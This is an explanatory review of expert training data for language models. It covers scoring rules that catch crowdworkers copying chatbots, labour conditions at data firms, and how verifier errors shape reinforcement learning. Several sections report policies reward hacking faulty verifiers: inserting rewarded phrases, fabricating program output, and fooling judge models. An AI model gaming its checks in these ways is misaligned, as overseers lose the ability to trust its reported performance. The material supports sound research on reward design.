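Developers who can't tell whether a worker used a model can try to make copying its answers unprofitable. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring rule for tasks in which workers choose from a fixed set of answers. The rule rewards agreement between workers only where a model's answer doesn't already explain that agreement.

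Simply rewarding agreement would favour cheats, since two people who copy the same chatbot agree almost every time. The developer therefore has a popular model answer the questions first and groups them by the model's answer. Within each group, a worker's score is

P(worker and peer agree on the same question) − P(their answers match on two different questions)

The second term corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does.

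Suppose that doctors compare pairs of replies, labelled A and B, and that the model prefers A in 100 of the pairs. Two doctors judge these 100 pairs independently. Both choose A in 60 and both choose B in 20. They disagree on the other 20, with each choosing A in half of them, so each doctor chooses A in 70 pairs overall. Their answers to the same pair match 80% of the time, while one doctor's answer to one pair matches the other's answer to a different pair 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Each doctor's score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22.

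The next table adds two less diligent workers. All three are scored against a doctor who does the work honestly.

| Worker | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every pair | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| Copies the model on a random half | 75% | 64% | 0.11 |
| Copies the model every time | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Someone who always copies the model will answer A to every pair in this group, so they match an honest doctor equally often whichever pair the doctor's answer comes from, and the score is zero. Two copiers also score zero, because they match 100% of the time on both measures. The developer repeats the calculation for the pairs in which the model prefers B, then averages the two results, weighted by how often the model gives each answer.

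For questions with more than two options, the rule's first step is to identify from the data which pairs of answers count as agreement. Two answers count as agreement if workers give them to the same question more often than chance would predict, given the model's answer. For example, grades of 7 and 8 out of 10 might count.

Zhang and colleagues checked the rule's assumptions on two sets of subjective labels, using five language models, and then added simulated cheats. The rule was the most robust of the methods they compared when honest workers and cheats were mixed together, but it works best when the developer's model resembles the one the cheats use. Two sets of model answers usually remain somewhat correlated even after the rule accounts for the developer's set, so copying can still earn a little.

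The rule is also much weaker against a worker who does the task and then combines their own answer with the model's, for instance by answering "yes" whenever either answer is "yes". Catching this may require many questions with known answers. Experts may do this more often than they copy the model's answers outright, since a specialist with a chatbot open can easily rely on it when unsure.

The rule can also give honest experts no credit. If the model is right about every pair in a group, two doctors who agree with it every time both score zero. That reflects how little new information the developer received, but it would be a poor basis for paying doctors who spent an afternoon confirming the model's judgments. Like other measures of agreement, the rule also rewards shared mistakes. It seems more useful for deciding whose work to audit than for setting pay.

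### Shrinking deadlines and sudden pauses

How likely experts are to cut corners depends partly on how firms treat them. The most detailed account of that treatment is Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Most used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

Nearly all of them said that, as projects went on, the demands grew while pay and the time per task fell. One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined a Mercor project writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. The project paused after two days and was soon cancelled. On a later, nearly identical project, she also had to find prompts that the model would fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

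Much of this instability begins with the developers. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a firm, which recruits chemists. Once they have produced a batch, work stops while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. The developer may then ask for something slightly different that takes longer to make. The original price no longer covers the work, so the firm cuts pay or asks the chemists to work faster. The developer may also decide it has enough data, or go to another supplier.

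Firms keep more contractors available than they need so that they are ready for the next order. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times feature by Lora Kelley republished in The Star, gives payment figures for August. At Mercor's listed average rate, those payments would cover roughly ten hours' work a week per contractor, about twice as many hours as in May. Several of Dzieza's interviewees had no other income and dropped whatever they were doing when new tasks appeared, because the tasks would soon be gone.

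Mercor records contractors' working time with Insightful, a program that monitors what they do on their computers. The program can classify time as unproductive, and Mercor may deduct that time from their pay. A television producer told Dzieza that colleagues who admitted to exceeding the target time sometimes disappeared from the project the next day. The producer began switching the program off while he read instructions, and he kept working unpaid when he ran over the target.

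Data firms say they need tracking software such as Insightful to record hours accurately and to stop people using AI. The two purposes conflict when deadlines are too short. A retail specialist had to design tasks that a model would fail, and her target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. Someone who still needed eight hours but claimed only three and a half would earn 44% of the advertised rate, or about $39 an hour on a rate of $90, while someone who finished on time with a chatbot's help would earn the full rate. The specialist turned Insightful off, asked chatbots how to make her prompts harder for them, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

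Her case and the producer's also suggest that recorded times are poor evidence of cheating. An honest expert who works off the clock looks just as fast as one who used a chatbot. If a firm sets the next target from those times, the unpaid hours could make the deadline even shorter.

Pay can also fall abruptly between projects. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a summary of Business Insider's coverage, reports that in November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta, and offered contractors a new one called Nova at $16 an hour, $5 less. More than 5,000 people had worked on Musen at its peak. A graphic designer told Dzieza that Nova was exactly the same job, tagging what appeared in Instagram videos. The work was general rather than specialist, but some of the people doing it had professional backgrounds. Contractors told Business Insider that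 earlier Mercor projects had paid as much as $60 an hour.

### What the companies say

Mercor called the information about Musen "inaccurate" without specifying what was wrong. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Two months before Musen ended, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said on a podcast that the most important thing was to have "phenomenal people that you treat incredibly well". He said Mercor paid an average of $95 an hour, compared with about $30 at Scale AI and Surge AI.

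Some contractors are satisfied. Those interviewed for Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) described the pay as excellent, and Dzieza spoke to a playwright who earned $10,000 a month. People with grievances may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the interviews how typical the bad experiences are. The complaints also extend beyond Mercor. Contractors on Surge AI's platform described logging in to find that all their tasks had vanished without explanation. Workers have filed class actions against Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, arguing that the firms control them too closely to call them independent contractors.

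### Does hurry make the data worse?

The reporting covers working conditions much better than their effect on the data. It includes a direct account of an expert who used chatbots because her deadline had shrunk, and employees of data firms told Dzieza that keeping out AI-written work was a constant battle. Neither source compares error rates before and after a pay cut or a shorter deadline. The closest evidence comes from *DeepFact*, in which specialists failed many hidden tests, most likely because they lacked time.

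Other effects are plausible but undocumented. Frequent pauses probably drive away experienced people, who can find steadier work, and each new group has to learn the instructions. Contradictory guidance would make labels inconsistent. According to the television producer, when professionals on one project asked for clarification, a manager replied with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment".

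Secrecy could do similar damage. Contractors often know the developer only as "the client", and confidentiality agreements forbid them to describe their tasks in any detail. One man whose job was to mark exactly when speakers started and stopped could only guess that the recordings would help chatbots hold a conversation. A worker might label a murmured "I see" one way for a chatbot that must not interrupt and another way for a transcription tool. If the instructions don't cover the case, a worker who doesn't know the purpose has to guess.

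Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since the tasks they buy reveal where their models are weak. But secrecy also prevents experts from showing a new employer what they have done. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence gives developers their pricing power.

A developer could measure the effect of deadlines fairly easily by assigning time limits at random and auditing the work. Expert tasks cost hundreds of dollars or more each, so at least one developer has probably tried this, but no results appear to be public.

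### Using AI openly

Bans on AI use are hard to enforce, so developers can instead give raters an approved model and record how they use it. A model can be most useful as a critic that points out possible errors for the rater to check. A well-known early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to find bugs in code. OpenAI reported that people who used it wrote more thorough critiques than people working without it, and flagged fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did on its own.

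In the more recent *DeepFact*, specialists became much more accurate when models proposed verdicts with supporting evidence, although the models were improving too. The specialists could check that evidence, unlike the MIT workers, who received suggested themes without reasons. An expert can quickly reject a bad objection when the critic points to a particular line of code or quotes the guideline an answer contradicts.

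Raters may still rely too heavily on AI suggestions. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people did so even when the suggestions were incorrect. Labelling the source may not help much, because the MIT workers found suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew the suggestions came from AI. An AI critic can also draw attention to the faults it is good at finding. A rater who has dealt with four valid comments about a proof's notation may stop before reaching the false step.

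One safeguard is for experts to record their own judgement before they see the model's, as the engineers did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The developer can then compare the experts' initial and revised judgements to see how often the model's criticism changed their minds. The developer can also insert some deliberately false criticisms to see who accepts them. If a separate group judges a sample of the same items without assistance, a close audit of the disagreements would show whether the model was correcting people's mistakes or introducing new ones.

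## Why do the same errors do different damage under reinforcement learning?

Some errors survive every check. How much harm they do depends on how training uses the data that contain them.

If 10 of 1,000 demonstrations for patients on warfarin wrongly recommend naproxen, a model that copies them learns to recommend it to such patients roughly 1% of the time. The number of bad examples is fixed before training begins, so the model's own outputs can't add to it.

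Under RL, the policy writes the answers that the verifier scores, and each round of scoring changes what the policy writes next. Suppose a judge model wrongly passes replies recommending naproxen if they cite a clinical guideline. At first, the policy might write such a reply only once in a hundred attempts. But each one is rewarded, which makes similar replies more likely, and by the end of training most replies could be of this kind.

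The same process can make other errors almost harmless. If a verifier rejects correct answers written as fractions, the policy can switch to decimals and lose very little.

### What random errors leave of the signal

The simplest errors to analyse are random ones, which depend only on whether the answer is right. Suppose that a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers (false positives) and fails 20% of right ones (false negatives). Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, a gap of 0.7. In general, the gap is

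J = (1 − false-negative rate) − false-positive rate

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones.

A verifier can have a high J even if most of its rewards go to wrong answers. If the policy gets a hard problem right in 10 of 100 attempts, the verifier in this example rewards about 8 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Training still favours the right answers, because each is eight times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

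Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO, the method that compares each attempt with others at the same prompt. If p is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, then in the simplest case

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With a positive J, wrong answers gradually disappear, and a smaller J mainly makes this slower. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

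They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on two passes through about 10,000 Python problems. A program ran each solution against the problem's tests and then randomly changed some of the results. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
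|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted it would. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. The formula suggests that this is because J/σ is lower for false positives when most answers are wrong. If only 12.8% of answers are right, a verifier that rejects 70% of right answers gives few rewards, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is 1.56. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards most answers, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is 0.68. The order reverses once the policy gets most answers right, so false positives should matter most on hard tasks, which are the ones developers buy from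 experts.

Random errors can also permanently lower final accuracy if training penalizes moving away from the starting policy. Under the standard objective with β = 3, a model that starts with 10% good answers ends with 69% if the rewards are correct. If random errors change the average rewards for good and bad answers from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.1, it ends with only 48%. A developer could recover the difference by raising β to about 4.3, but that would also amplify any other faults in the reward.

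### How much noise models have tolerated

Some models have learned well from very noisy rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, scoring right answers 0 and wrong ones 1. This left a J of only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. It reached 75.9% when no rewards were reversed.

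Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. J describes the average push that training gives, but not the random variation around it, which some models may not withstand. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a model's tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well it already suits the task.

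Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, examined how the arrangement of errors matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and measured the average share of tests its programs passed on 90 others. Training with correct rewards raised this share from 0.487 to 0.890. Reversing all the results for a randomly chosen 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

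Those losses are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. All three researchers work at Handshake AI, which sells expert data and so benefits if buyers accept some errors. However, they say their results do not establish a safe error rate.

Reversing a whole group is an unusually mild error. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so when 20% of groups are reversed, they offset an equal share of the 80% that are correct, leaving 60% of the original signal. The researchers also chose new groups to reverse each time a problem came up, so a later correct pass could offset an earlier mistake on the same problem.

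At the same rate, errors did more damage when they affected single attempts than when they affected whole groups of attempts. The best score was 0.900 with no errors, 0.891 when 10% of groups had their results reversed, and 0.864 when 10% of individual attempts did. If only one of eight attempts is right, a single false positive gives a wrong answer the same reward as the right one.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

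Now suppose that the verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives also passes every answer that contains a certain surface feature, such as a particular phrase. At first, 2% of attempts contain the feature, and all of these are wrong. Half of the other attempts are right. Answers with the feature always earn a reward of 1.0, while right answers earn 0.8 on average.

The extra fault barely changes the error rates at the start of training, lowering J only from 0.70 to 0.66. The next table shows the best policy under the standard objective as optimisation strength increases.

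| β | Answers with the feature | Right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 2% | 49% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 10% | 88% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 23% | 77% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 0.94 |
| 40 | 99% | 1% | 1.00 |

Training helps at first, because right answers are common and receive far higher rewards than ordinary wrong ones. With stronger optimisation, answers with the feature come to dominate. The reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

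*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested errors of this kind by training models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. A program could always determine whether an answer was right, so the researchers could introduce one fault at a time and still measure true accuracy. The table shows the percentage of new problems that two models solved at the first attempt.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
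|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No fault | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails right answers that use a common notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

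The last two faults look almost the same, but the models responded to them very differently. In the first case, they added the polite word to solutions that were otherwise mostly sound. Once every answer contained it, every answer earned full reward, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. In the second case, the models began to write what looked like a computer program followed by its output, but no program had run and the output was an arbitrary number.

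Egashira and colleagues predict which outcome a feature will lead to by calculating its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers with the feature would have if the verifier were perfect. In a group of eight attempts with two right answers, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the feature appears in one right answer and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3 = 0.19. If it appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

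The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a verifier that passed any answer containing a chosen three-word phrase, which differed between runs. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually caused a plateau, because they spread along with good solutions. Phrases with a negative one caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to disappear if they were rare. For example, two phrases had conditional advantages of −0.13 and −0.14, but accuracy fell to 2% with the one that initially appeared in 12.8% of answers and reached 89% with the one that initially appeared in 5.9%.

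A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. When the verifier passed near misses only above or only below the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start than when it passed both, but the models' final accuracy was lower. Rewarding errors in one direction apparently taught the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

A feature also has to be rewarded reliably to cause collapse. When the verifier accepted wrong answers with the programming word only half the time, training did not collapse and went almost as well as with no fault. Correct answers always received a reward of 1 in that experiment, so they were a better option than wrong answers with the word, which averaged 0.5.

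Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. A model couldn't adapt this way if the verifier rejected every right answer in some field, because no change in presentation would earn a reward.

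These faults and the task were deliberately simple, but reinforcement learning has exposed similar faults in real judge models. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which 94% of the outputs became the same short, empty phrase because the judge treated it as the beginning of careful reasoning. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers that the judge accepted.

False positives do not always lead to this. In a study of programming problems with weak tests, wrong programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the errors did not become more common. The policy does not seem to have learned a trick that worked across problems.

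The choice of verifier affects which kind of error is more likely. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Moving from fixed answers to rubrics and judge models therefore tends to add false positives, which a policy may learn to exploit.

### Wrong answer keys

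An expert's wrong answer key fits neither of these patterns. It rewards the same wrong answer every time the task comes up, so the error isn't random, but it doesn't give the policy a trick that works on other tasks.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of attempts, one popular wrong answer in 20%, and other wrong answers in the rest. If the answer key lists the popular wrong answer as correct, the right answer always gets a reward of 0 and the popular wrong answer always gets a reward of 1. J is then negative for this problem, even if it is close to 1 for the whole dataset.

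In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested this by using a model's own wrong answers as the answer keys. Earlier researchers had reported that such training did little harm, but about a sixth of their "wrong" keys were actually right. Zhu and Kang removed those and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems.

The resulting model was 9.0 points less accurate on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points less accurate on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training. Yet its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to give the answers that the wrong keys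 marked as correct.

When only 10% of the answer keys were wrong, scores fell by an average of 1.5 points, and the drop grew steadily as the share of wrong keys increased. A few wrong keys do not ruin a model, but the researchers found no share small enough to be harmless.

Errors made by people had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected the sample of 600 database-query tasks mentioned earlier, 62% of which had mistakes. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original tasks than on the corrected ones. This is probably the most direct evidence that carefully checking human-written data helps under RL, though the original error rate was unusually high.

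The titles "An imperfect verifier is good enough" and "Noisy data is destructive" therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Plesner and colleagues' main experiments used errors that were unrelated to the answer and changed each time a problem appeared, so longer training can average them out. Zhu and Kang's errors stayed the same and often matched answers the model was already likely to give, so longer training reinforces them.

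Most mistakes in expert data are probably closer to those in Zhu and Kang's study. An answer key doesn't change between passes, and the wrong keys that survive filtering for difficulty, or that an expert copied from a chatbot, tend to match answers the model already gives.

The results also depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced answer keys with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the keys were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems. Qwen's mathematics models may be a special case. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. In another experiment it cites, the model could complete more than half of the test's problems when given the first 60% of each,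 which suggests that it had seen them before. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so claims about how much noise models in general can tolerate are based mostly on one family of models.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Reward models and rubrics give scores on a scale, so it also matters where on the scale the errors fall. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that errors among the highest-scoring answers matter most. Suppose that the starting policy's answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let q(u) be the true quality of answers with score u. After training with optimisation strength β, the policy's average quality is

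∫ q(u) × βe^(βu) / (e^β − 1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1

The factor multiplying q(u) is the weight the trained policy gives to each score, and it rises exponentially with the score. At β = 10, 63% of the policy's answers come from what was the top tenth of scores before training, and less than 0.01% come from the bottom tenth. So a reward model could rank the worst answers in completely the wrong order without much effect.

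Mistakes in the highest scores have a different effect. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers contain a serious error but receive the highest scores. Such answers make up about 5% of the trained policy's answers at β = 5, 10% at β = 10 and 39% at β = 50.

Researchers call this reward-model overoptimisation. The score keeps rising while true quality first improves and then declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described it systematically in 2023. The traditional remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons of the policy's latest answers, which is slow and expensive. Overoptimisation can happen even without training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites work in which one model repeatedly revised its output using another model's evaluations, and the scores rose while the quality fell.

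The practical difficulty with rubrics is telling a very good answer from an excellent one. A rubric written from the prompt alone often gives both full marks. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong answers and add criteria that distinguished them. In one medical case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two said so.

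They used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base and compared the result with a stronger version of the same model. With the original rubrics, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons on medical questions. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, one pair of excellent answers to 26.5%, and four varied pairs of excellent answers to 34.4%. In longer training runs, models trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined using a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Models trained with rubrics refined using several varied pairs declined much later.

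The refined rubrics were still poor at telling strong answers apart. With ties counted as wrong, they identified the better of two in 48% of cases, up from 40% before refinement. The figure for weaker answers was 70%. The same model, GPT-4.1, wrote the rubrics and decided the comparisons, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Several of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells rubrics, but the experiment used none written by experts. Its results support giving any rubric writer excellent answers to compare.

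On tasks with an answer key, every right answer gets the top score, even if the reasoning behind it is bad. *FAPO* (2025) reports that such flawed solutions are useful early in training, when the policy can't yet produce a fully sound one and shortcuts help it reach right answers. Later they may hold the policy back by reinforcing unreliable methods. To prevent this, the paper uses a reward model that checks each step for errors.

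But a policy can exploit a step checker too. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that policies trained with a step checker began to add unnecessary steps or write nonsense. Limiting how much reward the steps could earn reduced the problem in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In a more recent experiment cited by *Checking the Checkers*, using a step checker as the main reward cut a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71% to 31%.

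### Why several judges may be little better than one

Adding more judge models helps catch one judge's mistakes only if the others don't make the same ones. If nine judges each erred in 10% of cases, independently of one another, a majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand cases, but if they all made the same errors, the majority would still be wrong 10% of the time.

Real judges seem to be closer to the second case. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the votes of nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. Under a standard formula for averaging correlated errors, n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44. Judges may share mistakes because their developers train them on similar text and sometimes on each other's outputs.

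Mistakes that judges share matter more under RL because the policy searches for answers that pass. In one experiment, policies trained with a reasoning model as the judge also learned to fool the separate, stronger judge that the researchers used to measure true quality. Their creative writing won 89.6% of comparisons on a public test scored by a judge model. A second judge may therefore miss an exploit that the policy developed against the first.

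A better judge also cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. During training on medical questions with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such increase with a strong judge. Yet when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer to the trained model's on 78% of prompts. Presumably, the policy had become better at meeting the criteria but worse at things they left out.

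### Which remedies work against which errors

Researchers have usually tested each remedy against only one kind of error, so a good result does not mean the remedy would work against another kind.

| Remedy | Errors in the test | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust training for known error rates | Right answers rejected because of their format | Score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without the adjustment | *Checking the Checkers* |
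| Adjust training for known error rates | Wrong answer keys | No consistent gain | Zhu and Kang |
| Have a small model recheck rejected answers | Right answers that a rule-based checker rejects | Gain of 2.6–2.8 points for 6% more training time | *Checking the Checkers* |
| Correct the answer keys | Human mistakes in database tasks | Gain of 5.7–12.1 points | Zhu and Kang |
| Retrain the judge on known exploits | Exploitable false positives | Prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found further exploits | *Checking the Checkers* |
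| Use a trusted verifier for some training steps | Exploitable false positives | Mostly cured plateaus, but prevented collapse only when used often | Egashira and colleagues |
| Refine rubrics by comparing several varied pairs of excellent answers | Errors among high-scoring answers | Later decline and better final results | Zhang and colleagues |

Adjusting for error rates fails on wrong answer keys because it assumes that every task is equally likely to have an error and that the error is unrelated to the model's tendencies. Even when Zhu and Kang used the true error rate for their mathematics data, which a developer would not normally know, the adjustment didn't help. Four other modifications to the training algorithm also failed to make up for wrong keys.

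The trusted verifier is the remedy to which experts could most obviously contribute. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it for one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the policies usually kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Having people provide those scores would be expensive. Each training run had 500 steps with 256 answers per step, so scoring one step in ten means scoring 12,800 answers. At five minutes per answer and $90 an hour, experts would cost about $96,000 for a single small run, or about $480,000 if they scored every second step.

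Having an expert periodically read a few dozen of the current policy's highest-scoring answers would cost far less. That is too few to train on, but an expert who saw the same odd phrase or unsupported claim in most of them could stop the run before the policy learned to rely on it.

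## What is lost when tasks, solutions and answers lack variety?

Correcting every error in a dataset doesn't add what is missing from it. Variety can be missing from the tasks that experts supply, the methods a model uses to solve them, or the answers it gives to users. A lack of variety in one doesn't imply a lack in the others. For example, a model trained on tasks from every branch of medicine might still use the same method for all of them, and a model that can begin a story in ten ways might use only one.

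### Tasks the model sometimes solves

Under GRPO, a task teaches the model something only if some attempts score higher than others. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts includes at least one success and at least one failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate on the task | Useful groups, 8 attempts | Useful groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
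| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops any prompt that the model solves in all of its attempts or in none. A task that the model solves 2% of the time is therefore usually wasted in groups of 8 attempts but usually useful in groups of 64. Partial credit from rubrics can make some such tasks useful even in small groups. Li and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends on the combination of task, model and sampling method. Calling a task "medium" means little without naming the model, the number of attempts, the verifier and the date of the measurement.

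The spread of scores also affects how fast the model learns. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection AI, gives a simple equation for it:

rate of change of average reward = κη × σ

σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. For a task that the model either passes or fails, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.14 at 2% or 98%. Reward should therefore rise about 3.6 times as fast on a task with a 50% success rate as on one at 2% or 98%. Beam's developers fitted the constant on one run and used the equation to predict the gains of separate parts of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. Many of those parts concerned the model's conduct, so the result doesn't show that the equation works equally well for, say, chemistry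 problems.

As training proceeds and success rates rise, some tasks stop being useful, while others that the model had never solved become useful. It therefore makes sense for developers to keep unsolved tasks if a second expert has confirmed the answers.

Selecting tasks by difficulty can also reduce their variety. Suppose a developer buys 500 legal tasks and 500 chemistry tasks, then keeps only those the model solves on some attempts but not others. If 400 legal tasks and 50 chemistry tasks remain, legal tasks make up 89% of the training set instead of half.

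### What a mixture of tasks covers

A larger dataset does not necessarily cover more. According to Li and colleagues, coverage depends on where the tasks came from, how the developer mixed and filtered them, and which model wrote the solutions. OpenThoughts, an open project that collects reasoning data, studied these choices by changing them separately. This is useful because adding a new source of tasks usually also changes the dataset's size and difficulty. *Structure Trumps Size*, which Li and colleagues also review, found that the structure of the data can matter more than its size or its cleanliness in the usual sense.

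Neither project shows how many fields a developer should hire experts from. To find out, one could train a model on 1,000 tasks from a single field, train an identical model on 100 tasks from each of ten fields, and test both on an eleventh field. The experiments with expert rubrics described earlier did not vary the number of fields while keeping the number of tasks fixed.

How much is lost depends on how well skills carry over between fields. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue that today's models are still bad at solving unfamiliar problems by combining familiar pieces, so each new domain needs its own training data. Their remedy is a harness, software that breaks a large task into calls to the model that each resemble something it has practised. There is some evidence that skills do carry over, since models trained on CoreCraft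 and ComplexConstraints improved on quite different tests. Those gains were mostly in general skills such as following instructions and using tools. Practice in one field is unlikely to teach a model specialist facts from another, such as the safe dose of a drug.

Developers seem to have responded by training on a great many tasks. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts the scale of RL for agents at about a million environments. The share of the economy those environments represent is not public, but public tests give a hint.

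Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests of AI agents with the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. A language model matched each test prompt to the work tasks it resembled, and a work task counted as covered if it matched at least five prompts. Only 924 work tasks (5%) were covered, and 208 occupations (23%) had at least one covered task. The table shows some of the 22 job families.

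| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 |
| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Coverage is uneven within families too. The tests include many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

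The map counts test prompts, not training data, so developers may have privately trained models heavily in areas it shows as blank. It also leaves out tests that only ask questions, which probably excludes HealthBench and understates the coverage of medicine. Mercor calls the results provisional and acknowledges that any incomplete list of tests makes coverage look too low. The company also sells data that could fill the gaps. Still, where no public test exists, outsiders cannot easily notice that a model is weak.

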